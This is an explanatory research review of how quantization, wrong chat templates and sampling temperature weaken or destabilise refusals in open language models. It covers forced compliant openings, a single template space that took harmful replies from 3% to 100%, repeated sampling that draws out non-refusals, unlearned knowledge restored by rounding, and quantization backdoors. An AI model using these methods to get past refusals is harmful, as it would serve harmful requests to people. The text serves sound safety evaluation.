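Kaya converted three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, to 4 bits with the default settings of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. These settings use the simple method from the earlier worked example. An 8-bit build of each model served as a control, since 8-bit quantization leaves likelihood almost unchanged.

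In the forced-start test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue from eight fixed tokens of a compliant reply, written by a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. In the free-start test, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own opening. The two copies being compared answered the same prompts, and only prompts where their verdicts differed were counted. If the copies were equally safe, each should be the safer one on about half of those prompts.

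| Model | Forced start, 8-bit | Forced start, 4-bit | Free start, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | -2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -1.2 | 0.0 | **-10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | -1.2 | -1.6 | +3.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of replies that a language model labelled harmful or compliant. Only the two in bold were statistically significant in the main tests.

When the start of its reply was forced, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. On 68 prompts only the 4-bit copy's reply was harmful, and on 33 only the original's was. Kaya's own labels gave a much larger shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), probably because the judge counted fewer cut-off replies as harmful. Labels from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, gave a shift of 11.0 points. The shift is in the same direction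 under all the labels, but its size remains uncertain.

The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it wasn't better at recognising harm. When Kaya made both copies begin with "Sure, here is", the difference between them on the jailbreak prompts nearly disappeared. That fits the account in which the choice of opening decides the reply.

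Small test sets can exaggerate the effect of quantization on refusal. On an initial 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Over-refusal also changes in both directions. Abbas and colleagues gave each of their eight small models 250 safe prompts. At 4 bits, over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the average over all models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%. None of the changes at 8 bits was significant.

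Lost ability doesn't explain Kaya's shifts either. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood of the three models at 4 bits, 0.038 per token, but had the largest free-start shift. Qwen2.5-3B lost the most in the MXFP4 format, yet its forced-start rate there moved by only 0.7 points. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, that build failed to end its turn and wrote the user's next message. Likelihood is a narrow measure of ability, though, and Kaya ran no task benchmark.

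To separate the pattern of the errors from their size, Kaya made copies at full precision and added artificial errors to the weights. The weight of 0.0137 from the earlier example had an error of -0.0057. The versions were these:

- Mirrored: every error changes sign, so the example weight becomes 0.0194.
- Shuffled: the errors stay the same, but weights in the same row and group of 64 swap them at random.
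- Gaussian: random numbers replace the errors, scaled so that the total size in each row of weights is unchanged.
- Scaled: every error is halved or doubled, so the example weight becomes 0.01085 or 0.0023.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +4.8 | -10.7 |
| Mirrored | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | -5.8 |
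| Double size | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Adding the real error nearly reproduced the shifts of the actual 4-bit builds, so the method works. Random versions of the error shifted Qwen2.5-3B by an average of +0.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by -1.1, both small enough to be chance. Mirrored errors moved each model in the opposite direction, and larger amounts of the real error increased the original shift.

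A simple approximation explains why. For small errors, the change in a decision margin is roughly

Σ g(j)·e(j)

where e(j) is the error of weight j and g(j) is how strongly the margin responds to that weight. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Random errors make the sum positive or negative with equal chance, so they average out over many versions. A single random version can still land well away from zero, as one Gaussian version did when it made Llama-3.2-3B comply 6.5 points more often. Size therefore limits how far behaviour can move, but the pattern sets the direction. That also helps to explain the safer record of 8-bit copies. Their levels are 17 times closer together, so even an unlucky pattern has little to work with.

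The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. All three Llama copies with shuffled error were less compliant than the original, by 4.8 points on average, which is nearly half the shift caused by the real error. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift doesn't reverse with the sign of the error, so some of it may be a general response to disturbance. For both models, the mirrored copy differed clearly from the copy with the real error but not significantly from the original.

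The half-size error changed Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood by 0.005 per token, which is probably too little for an ordinary check of a copy to detect, but it still made the model comply 5.8 points less often.

Different quantization methods produce different errors, so they can shift the same model differently. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. The GGUF build Q4_K_M did not significantly change either rate, although it changed the verdict on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Kaya compared the methods' errors using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated patterns. Similarity to the default method's errors was about 0.3 for GPTQ, while for AWQ it was 0.04 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B.

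Damage to ordinary text is much more consistent between methods. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of methods at 3 to 4 bits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. If one method made a model worse at a passage of web text, the other tended to as well, with an average correlation of 0.82. A good result for general text under one build may therefore be a fair guide to another, while a good refusal rate may not be. The comparison is loose, because Chang and colleagues measured which passages were most affected and Kaya measured shifts in a rate.

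These results come from three small models from two developers. Kaya was the only human annotator, and the hand labels cover only the forced start, so the Llama-3.2-3B result depends entirely on automatic judges. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models it assessed. Each copy gave one greedy reply of up to 128 tokens per prompt, whereas deployed chat models usually sample. Six random versions per model are also few for estimating how much random error can change refusal. The experiment is strong evidence that a rounding pattern can determine whether refusal rises or falls, but we can't infer much from it about how large the change would be in a frontier model.

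### What changes inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the change in the model's activations. They find the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) applied this method to compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Some were quantized with AWQ or an 8-bit method, and others were pruned, which sets less important weights to zero.

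A single direction still controlled refusal in every copy. Removing it from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction was strongest at the same layer and token position as before in all four quantized copies, but at a different layer or position in four of the five pruned ones. Kaya cites a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the directions before and after quantization.

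A stable direction doesn't guarantee stable refusals, and Kadadekar found it nearly unchanged even in builds that had stopped refusing. Chhabra and Khalili's comparison of attack success covers only pruned copies, so it doesn't test the point. The direction tells where in the activations refusing and complying differ. Whether the model refuses a particular request depends on how far its activations lie along that direction, which is the projection

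r·x

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the activation at the point where the reply begins. Rounding can leave r alone and still move x, and requests close to the boundary may then cross it.

Kaya measured this projection. The 4-bit error lowered it by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B, which complied more, and raised it by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, which complied less. The mirrored errors moved it the opposite way in both models. But a Gaussian version of the error lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.66 without making the model much more compliant. The real 4-bit build lowered it even further, by 1.42, in the free start, where behaviour did not shift significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the doubled error caused the largest drop in compliance but lowered the projection instead of raising it. The projection is part of what changes, but it can't be used to tell a safe build from an unsafe one.

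*Silent Alarm*, the July 2026 study, looked at the words a model seems ready to use just before it starts its reply. It used the activations at each layer to estimate which vocabulary tokens they make available for later output, a set called J-space. It then counted words about danger or refusal and words about complying, on 313 forbidden prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. Its measure is the chance that a random forbidden prompt brings up more danger words than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

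At full precision, the score was about 0.97 or higher for Gemma-2-9B and for Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Rounding to 8 bits changed it by at most about 0.01 in all six models tested. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably only in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.895 to about 0.854. The same score for compliance words shifted towards forbidden prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 in all three standard Qwen3 models. The researchers conclude that the main vulnerability of quantized models is increased compliance on dangerous prompts.

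Their own behavioural test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B, and stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B. The internal signal may reflect a loss of safety margin that the test prompts were too easy to expose, or a change in the wording of refusals, since polite refusals use some of the same words as compliance.

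### Why unlearned knowledge can return

Rounding can also undo changes a developer made to a finished model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or instructions for a dangerous procedure. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, reported that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits could restore much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

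Quantization can erase these edits because they are small. A developer wants to remove one body of knowledge and keep everything else, so the training changes each weight only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves the example weight from 0.0137 to 0.0142. The nearest levels are 0.008 and 0.024, and both values round to 0.008, so the edit disappears. If the weights are spread evenly between levels 0.016 apart, a change of 0.0005 moves only about 3% of them across a rounding boundary. At 8 bits, where the levels are 0.00094 apart, it moves about half.

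Most weights in the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model are identical to those in a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning. The exceptions are weights that unlearning pushed across a rounding boundary, which change by a full step and keep a coarse trace of the edit. Larger edits would survive rounding better, but they would also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

Rounding clearly did not erase refusal training in Kaya's study, even though refusal training, like unlearning, adjusts an existing model. With no tokens fixed, the 4-bit copies gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.4% of the requests, far fewer than a model without refusal training would. Safety training probably changes the weights more, or in more places, than a narrow unlearning edit does, but Kaya did not measure that.

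*Silent Alarm* tested a version of Qwen3-4B from which someone had deleted the refusal direction. The deletion had removed safety behaviour and left a danger-recognition score of 0.593. At 4 bits the score rose to about 0.68. *Silent Alarm* suggests that rounding partly undid the deletion and so restored some recognition. But behaviour changed only slightly, with harmful replies falling from 90.4% to 87.5%, and a phrase search found no refusals in either version.

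Rounding errors can also be engineered on purpose, so that a model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

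## What happens to refusal when the chat template is wrong?

A wrong chat template can weaken a model's refusals even when every weight is correct. In the most extreme case Lin and colleagues measured, adding one space to the end of the template raised one model's share of harmful replies from 3% to 100%. The extra space hardly affected two other models of about the same size.

### How templates go wrong

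Most templates follow the same plan. For a conversation with a single request, the model receives these pieces in order:

1. A marker for the start of the text.
2. The system turn: a marker that names the system role, the operator's instructions and an end marker.
3. The user turn: a marker that names the user's role, the request and an end marker.
4. The assistant header: a marker that names the assistant's role. The model writes its reply directly after it.

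Role markers differ between models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists those of three. Llama 3.1 puts the role's name between two header markers, Qwen2.5 puts it after a start marker, and Gemma 2 has its own start-of-turn marker. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that the same role becomes an entirely different sequence of tokens in each model family. A tokenizer recognizes only its own model's markers, so it usually breaks another model's marker into brackets and word fragments, which the model reads as odd text that a user might have typed.

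A template can go wrong by accident in at least five ways:

| Mistake | How it can happen |
|---|---|
| Missing markers | Someone shortens the template, or the software leaves out a start or end marker |
| Extra character | A stray space or line break stays at the end of the template |
| Another model's template | An engineer switches models and keeps the old template |
| No template | A program sends the request as plain text |
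| No system message | The template has no place for one, or the program drops it |

Gemma 2, for instance, has no system role. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* gave Llama and Qwen a system message asking for safe answers, but had to run Gemma without one.

Some of these mistakes have turned up in widely used software. The code change *fix* (SmartestWashingMachine, 2025) corrected llama.cpp's script for making GGUF files, which had not used the template file supplied with some models in Mistral's own format. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, one poster quotes a template of only a few lines for Gemma 4 in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The poster calls it "very likely incomplete" but notes that it can appear to work in a simple chat with one question. Companies that host other developers' models can make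 the same mistakes.

Even a correct template doesn't always produce the same text. Llama's template inserts a date into the prompt, and Kaya fixed that date to make runs on different days comparable. Some templates also contain the setting that turns a model's reasoning on or off.

### Why refusal may depend on the markers

Safety training takes place in one chat format, so it directly trains a model to refuse harmful requests only when they have that format's usual markers around them. Refusal does generalise to other formats, but how far varies by model.

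Refusal may also depend directly on the template markers. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the fixed stretch of template between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. The model always processes this stretch just before choosing its first word, so training can easily put the decision to refuse there. Leong and colleagues found that the safety decisions of various chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in this region, and argue that this helps jailbreaks work. Detaching the safety mechanism from the region looked promising as a defence.

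*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this with a different experiment, which inserted the assistant header again partway through a reply and examined the activations at those tokens. The activations clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation was clearer when the header came later in the reply. The pattern held across Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. If a model's activations distinguish harmful content most clearly at the header, a template with a damaged or missing header may leave the model without its usual cue to refuse.

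Refusal can become attached to arbitrary wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on safe replies that gave only reasons, without an explicit refusal. A second version, trained with "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reply, refused harmless requests more often, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. This is only indirect evidence about templates, because the experiment changed the start of the reply and the template comes before it.

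### One extra space

The best-known test of a small template error began as a mistake. In 2024, Lin and colleagues accidentally added a space to the end of Vicuna-7B's template in another experiment, and the model began to answer harmful requests. They then repeated the change on eight open models, with 100 harmful requests each:

| Model | Harmful replies, correct template | Harmful replies, extra space |
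|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight as vulnerable, which is generous because MPT's rise could be chance and Falcon complied with most requests anyway. The other four changed a lot. The larger, 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco also rose, from 1% to 72% and from 12% to 93% respectively.

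The tokenizer normally joins a space to the word that follows, so a space rarely stands alone as a token. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. A model whose input ends in a lone space therefore tends to continue with a number, which starts a list. Helpful answers are often lists. About 27% of the 365,184 replies in a collection of ChatGPT conversations contained "1.". Many of the models began replies to harmful requests with a number when the template had the extra space, but none did with the correct template.

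This account also explains why Llama-2 was immune. Llama-2 begins every reply with a space, so an extra one at the end of the template only adds what the model would have written anyway. To test the idea, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary examples, starting each example with a space for one copy. With the extra space in the template, that copy gave harmful replies to 23% of requests, compared with 99% for the other. Adding punctuation marks instead of a space could still make it give harmful replies.

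The position of the error matters a great deal. A space at the start of Vicuna's template, before the request or directly after it left the harmful share at 3%. Part of the reason lies in attention, the step in which each position in the text draws information from earlier ones. The share that the last token draws from token j is

a(j) = exp(u(j)) / Σ exp(u(r))

where u(j) measures how well token j matches the last token, and the sum runs over all tokens r. An extra token early in the text adds one more term to the sum, so all the other shares shrink by the same factor. If two tokens score 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27%. An added token that scores 2 cuts them to 42% and 16%, but the first still gets 2.7 times as much as the second. An extra token at the end becomes the new last token, so every u(j) changes and the model may attend to quite different parts of the request.

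Lin and colleagues prove that some token could make the last position ignore the parts of the input that matter for safety. The proof covers a single attention step and doesn't show that the space is such a token.

They also tried each model with the other models' templates. Every model except Mistral tended to give more harmful replies in the wrong template. This result is probably less reliable than the extra-space result, because their phrase search counts gibberish as harmful and a badly wrong template is more likely to produce gibberish. When they read the replies, they found this problem with other added characters, such as the hash sign. The extra space did the most harm in each model's correct template, so using the right template does not protect against a small error in it.

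### Chat markers or plain text

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, can weaken refusals even when it is harmless. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared whole templates to see whether the template affects how much refusals weaken.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it with several templates. Templates with Llama's instruction markers put the model in "chat mode", and those without put it in "text mode". One template also included Meta's recommended safety prompt for Llama 2, an instruction to be helpful and avoid harmful content. The test requests came from DirectHarm4, a set of 400 they built from categories where fine-tuned models often fail to refuse. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

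| Template at test time | Original model | Fine-tuned in chat mode, no safety prompt | Fine-tuned in the same template as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 11.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Text layout of Alpaca, an earlier chat model | 16.3% | 33.5% | 57.5% |
| Chat markers | 2.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Chat markers around the Alpaca layout | 4.8% | 20.5% | 46.4% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 0.0% | 1.1% | 18.1% |

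The first column shows how the template affects the original, unaltered model. It gave 47 harmful replies to the 400 requests without the chat markers and 11 with them. On AdvBench, whose requests are easier to recognise as harmful, it gave one harmful reply to 520 requests either way, so a test with only easy requests would have missed the problem.

The second column is more striking. The weights are the same throughout, yet the harmful share ranges from about 1% to 34% depending only on the template. Lyu and colleagues conclude that chat mode is generally safer than text mode, but in the last column the Alpaca layout inside chat markers did worse than plain text.

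Fine-tuning weakened refusals most when requests came in the same format as the training examples. A copy fine-tuned in plain text gave harmful replies to 40.1% of requests in plain text but only 7.8% in chat mode. This may be because thousands of maths examples teach the model to answer any request in that format. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding the prompt afterwards.

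Their results also show that losing the system message doesn't always increase harmful replies. The copy fine-tuned with the safety prompt gave fewer harmful replies without it (6.8%) than with it (18.1%). But the prompt helped models that weren't fine-tuned. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 0.8% of requests with it and 27.3% without it.

### Tests from 2026

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed parts of the template one at a time. They used three small models released in 2024 and harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with a separate language model as judge. These are the shares of requests that the unaltered models fulfilled:

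| Format at test time | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| No start-of-text or end-of-turn markers | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| No role markers | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Request alone, no template | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Every change raised the harmful share, but by very different amounts. Llama got steadily worse as more of the template was removed. Qwen was worst when only the role markers were missing, so a partial template can be more dangerous than none. Gemma changed little. In a separate comparison with the chat markers removed, which should closely match the last row, Budathoki and colleagues got 35.4%, 17.8% and 33.9%. Differences of about three points are therefore probably noise.

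On a second test set, SORRY-Bench, plain text raised the harmful share from 26.7% to 35.2% for Llama, from 16.0% to 19.9% for Gemma and from 36.3% to 44.9% for Qwen. The harmful share also rose for all three models on HarmBench, where the increases for Llama and Qwen were larger.

The template's markers strengthen refusal in these models, but the safety mechanism doesn't seem to be anchored entirely in the template. With no template, Llama still didn't fulfil about two-thirds of the harmful requests, and Gemma behaved almost normally.

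The study was mainly about distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger model's output probabilities. Its distillation results agree with those of Lyu and colleagues. Distilling Gemma on harmless examples in the chat format raised its share of harmful responses on SORRY-Bench from 16.0% to 51.4%. Using the same examples in plain text raised it only to 19.2%. Both tests used the chat format.

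Budathoki and colleagues then compared the refusal direction before and after distillation. After chat-format distillation, its cosine similarity to the original was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. After plain-text distillation, it was at least 0.97 for all three, about the same as after quantization. Further training in the chat format apparently affects the mechanism behind refusal much more directly than training in plain text does.

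People can also exploit a missing template. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which covers 32 open models and eight commercial ones, identifies text-completion interfaces as a safety risk.

All these direct tests, apart from those on GPT-3.5 Turbo, used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Newer and larger models have probably seen more varied formats in training, which could make them less sensitive to a wrong template. But their templates are far more complicated, with separate markers for reasoning and tool calls, so there are more ways to get them wrong.

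### Would anyone notice?

A badly wrong template often spoils ordinary answers too. Lin and colleagues saw replies in the wrong language or format, or on the wrong subject. The people running the model want it to work, so they are likely to look for the cause, and on this view they fix most of the dangerous template errors early.

Maths scores give a rough check of this argument, since both 2024 studies measured them on GSM8K alongside safety:

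| Model and change | Maths score | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, extra space added | 38.7% → 36.3% | 21% → 58% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, chat markers removed | 20.3% → 15.3% | 2.8% → 11.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety prompt removed | 6.5% → 20.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety prompt removed | 69.5% → 71.1% | 0.8% → 27.3% |

Removing Llama's chat markers lowered its maths score by about a quarter, which an operator who tested the model on maths would probably notice. The extra space lowered Mistral's maths score by only 2.4 points, while its share of harmful responses nearly tripled. Few people would investigate such a small drop, particularly without a score from the correct template for comparison.

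Removing the safety prompt improved the maths score in both models and tripled it for Llama. Somebody who tried several templates and kept the one with the best maths score would have rejected the safest one. Testing a model's ability catches some template errors, but it can also lead an operator to choose a less safe setup.

Whether people notice a wrong chat template depends on what they use the model for. Gemma 4's shortened template reportedly seems fine in a simple chat, and problems would more likely appear when the model has to call a tool. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a loss of refusals could go unnoticed for a long time.

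### A wrong template on a quantized model

A copy of a model can have both rounded weights and a wrong template, and the combined damage could be larger than the sum of the two. If we again treat rounding as random noise, and a refusal's margin is three times the noise's standard deviation, quantization alone flips the refusal 0.1% of the time. A wrong template that cuts the margin to half a standard deviation would not flip the refusal on its own, because the refusing token still leads, but combined with the rounding noise it would flip the refusal 31% of the time.

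This calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that the two effects are independent. The experiments above can't confirm it, because Kaya changed the weights but kept the default templates, while Lin and colleagues and Budathoki and colleagues changed the templates but didn't quantize the models.

Quantization can also damage the model's handling of format. Kaya's MXFP4 build, for example, sometimes wrote the user's next message even though the template was correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in coding agents, models that write and run programs. Quantizing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with AWQ changed its accuracy little, but "invalid returns", a category separate from wrong answers and code that doesn't compile, rose from 21.7 to 29.0 per run. Devstral, another coding model, instead produced fewer invalid returns and more wrong answers after quantization.

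Very small models at very low precision are probably the most exposed. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether GGUF builds could still define rare words. It recommends assuming that models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters lose this knowledge below 4 bits, even when they still write fluently. Some 2-bit builds were unusable, and their files contained no warning. The study didn't test refusal or templates, but a model that has trouble with common words is unlikely to follow a complicated template reliably.

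Template differences can also distort comparisons between quantization methods. A single space shifted Vicuna's result by 97 points, so a small difference in prompt layout between programs could explain much of the drop in refusals in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. Auditors can't separate that effect from the effect of rounding unless they compare the exact tokens each build received.

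## Do temperature and other inference settings weaken refusal?

A higher temperature makes refusals less reliable, because a model that declines a request on one attempt becomes more likely to fulfil it on another. The average share of harmful replies often changes much less, and in some tests it doesn't rise at all. An operator can change the temperature without altering the weights or the chat template, and can easily do so by accident.

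### What temperature does to a close refusal

The sampler divides every token's score by the temperature before it turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidate openings, a refusing one with score s(r) and a compliant one with score s(c), the chance of the compliant opening is

p(c) = exp(s(c)/T) / (exp(s(r)/T) + exp(s(c)/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(m/T))

where T is the temperature and m is the decision margin, s(r) - s(c). A margin of 2 in favour of refusing gives these probabilities:

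| Temperature | Compliant opening, one attempt | At least one compliant opening in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 90% |

With greedy decoding, the same model would refuse every time. With a margin of 10, the compliant opening comes up only about once in 800 attempts, even at a temperature of 1.5.

A higher temperature can also make a model refuse more often, as it does when the compliant opening leads by 2. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. The model favours refusal by a very wide margin on 90, favours refusal by 2 on another 5 and favours compliance by 2 on the last 5. Greedy decoding gives 5 harmful replies. At a temperature of 1.0 the expected number is still 5, with 0.6 from the close requests where refusal leads and 4.4 from those where compliance leads. This average can hide a good deal of instability, because if someone sends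 each request five times, about half of the ten close requests will get both a refusal and a compliant reply.

Top-p sampling can mask the effect up to a point. Suppose the software applies the temperature first and then a top-p of 0.9. At a temperature of 0.7, the refusing opening has 95% of the probability, so the sampler discards the compliant one and the model always refuses. At 1.0, the refusing opening has only 88%, so the compliant one stays in and keeps its 12%.

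Developers recommend different temperatures for different models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* ran open models at their recommended settings, which were 0.6 for one version of Qwen3-Next, 0.7 for another and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. Without the companion file that holds these values, a program uses its own default, which is 1.0 in Hugging Face's software. That would be higher than recommended for both Qwen models and lower for Seed-OSS. The sampling code can also be faulty, as Anthropic's was for a time.

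### One reply or several

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Llama Guard judged whether the replies were safe, and it agreed with people on 88.2% of a labelled sample. For R1-7B, a small DeepSeek model, the share of requests for which all five sampled replies were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference.

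A score that requires every sampled reply to a request to be safe can fall because replies vary more, even if the average reply is no worse. At its default temperature of 0.6, R1-7B gave safe replies 35.3% of the time on a set of 60 harmful requests, but all five replies were safe for only 15.0% of the requests. With greedy decoding on the full set of 310 requests, 36.4% of its replies were safe, almost the same as the 35.3% at temperature 0.6, although the sets differ.

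The same gap appeared in DeepSeek's full-size R1, which at 671 billion parameters is one of the few very large models in this literature. At a temperature of 1.0, 93.7% of its replies were safe, but 13 of the 60 requests drew at least one unsafe reply in five attempts.

Erik Larsen measured the instability directly in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the sampler's random draws) at each. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. These are the shares that received more than one label from the seed alone:

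| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The first row should be zero in theory, because greedy decoding involves no random draw. In practice Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched.

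Some of the flips are also less serious because they are only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged these two labels, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The very unstable requests were mostly for copyrighted text. In Llama-3.1-8B, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted requests into these categories by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the results fit the idea that temperature matters most for requests that were already borderline for the model.

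But average compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature (1.0). Larsen suspects that sampling at a higher temperature produced less coherent replies that failed to answer the request. That is plausible because Larsen used no top-p or top-k cutoff, so the sampler could pick any token in the vocabulary.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, avoided much of that problem by using sampling cutoffs that keep text coherent at high temperatures. They tested seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, at temperatures up to 2.0. With one sample per prompt at 2.0, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused with greedy decoding. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

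If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of failing, about 57% of the prompts would have lost at least one refusal in ten attempts. The observed figures are lower, which suggests that the failures cluster on certain prompts, as the margin account predicts. Part of the gap arises because an incoherent reply counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent non-refusal. Some lost refusals were also improvements, because about half of the 2,650 prompts were ones a model should answer, and models wrongly refuse some of those.

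Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the serving software first generates the opening of the reply with greedy decoding. If the opening reads like a refusal, the software finishes and returns that reply. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples as usual. This raised the share of refusals kept to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests the model didn't refuse. The check is part of the serving software, so a copy of the weights does not include it.

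### Why some studies find little effect

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), an earlier study, seems to contradict all this. It tested whether small random edits to harmful requests could break refusals, and ranked the influence of several other factors. Output sampling ranked last, and the paper comments that it "only rarely decreases safety (and tends to improve it)".

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because in the same study, raising the temperature increased the success rate for unedited requests. The ranking apparently refers to random edits and sampling used together, where sampling mostly lowered the success rate. Someone who already tries many variations of a request has probably found the ones that work, and extra randomness can then turn a compliant reply back into a refusal. For one kind of edit, however, random edits and sampling reinforced each other in Llama 2, Llama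 3 and Phi 3.

The effect of temperature also varies by model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in models built on Llama and Mistral. The average harmfulness score was higher at 0.7 in every Llama-based model, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

The range of temperatures tested also matters. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model, with a top-p of 0.9. Up to a temperature of 1.0, the share of unsafe responses stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one set of harmful requests and between 5.2% and 6.4% on another. At 1.3 it rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. The top-p cutoff may partly explain why the shares changed so little up to 1.0, for the reason given above. At 1.6 the model's text broke down, so the fact that one scoring method counted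 no fulfilled requests is not evidence of safety. Two identical greedy runs differed by up to 0.9 percentage points, so the small changes below 1.0 could easily be noise.

A lower temperature isn't always safer for a particular request. *Q-resafe* gives an example in which Llama-2-7B-Chat refused at its default temperature of 0.9 but complied at 0.7. One reply is little evidence of how the model behaves on average, but it is consistent with refusal and compliance having similar probabilities for that request.

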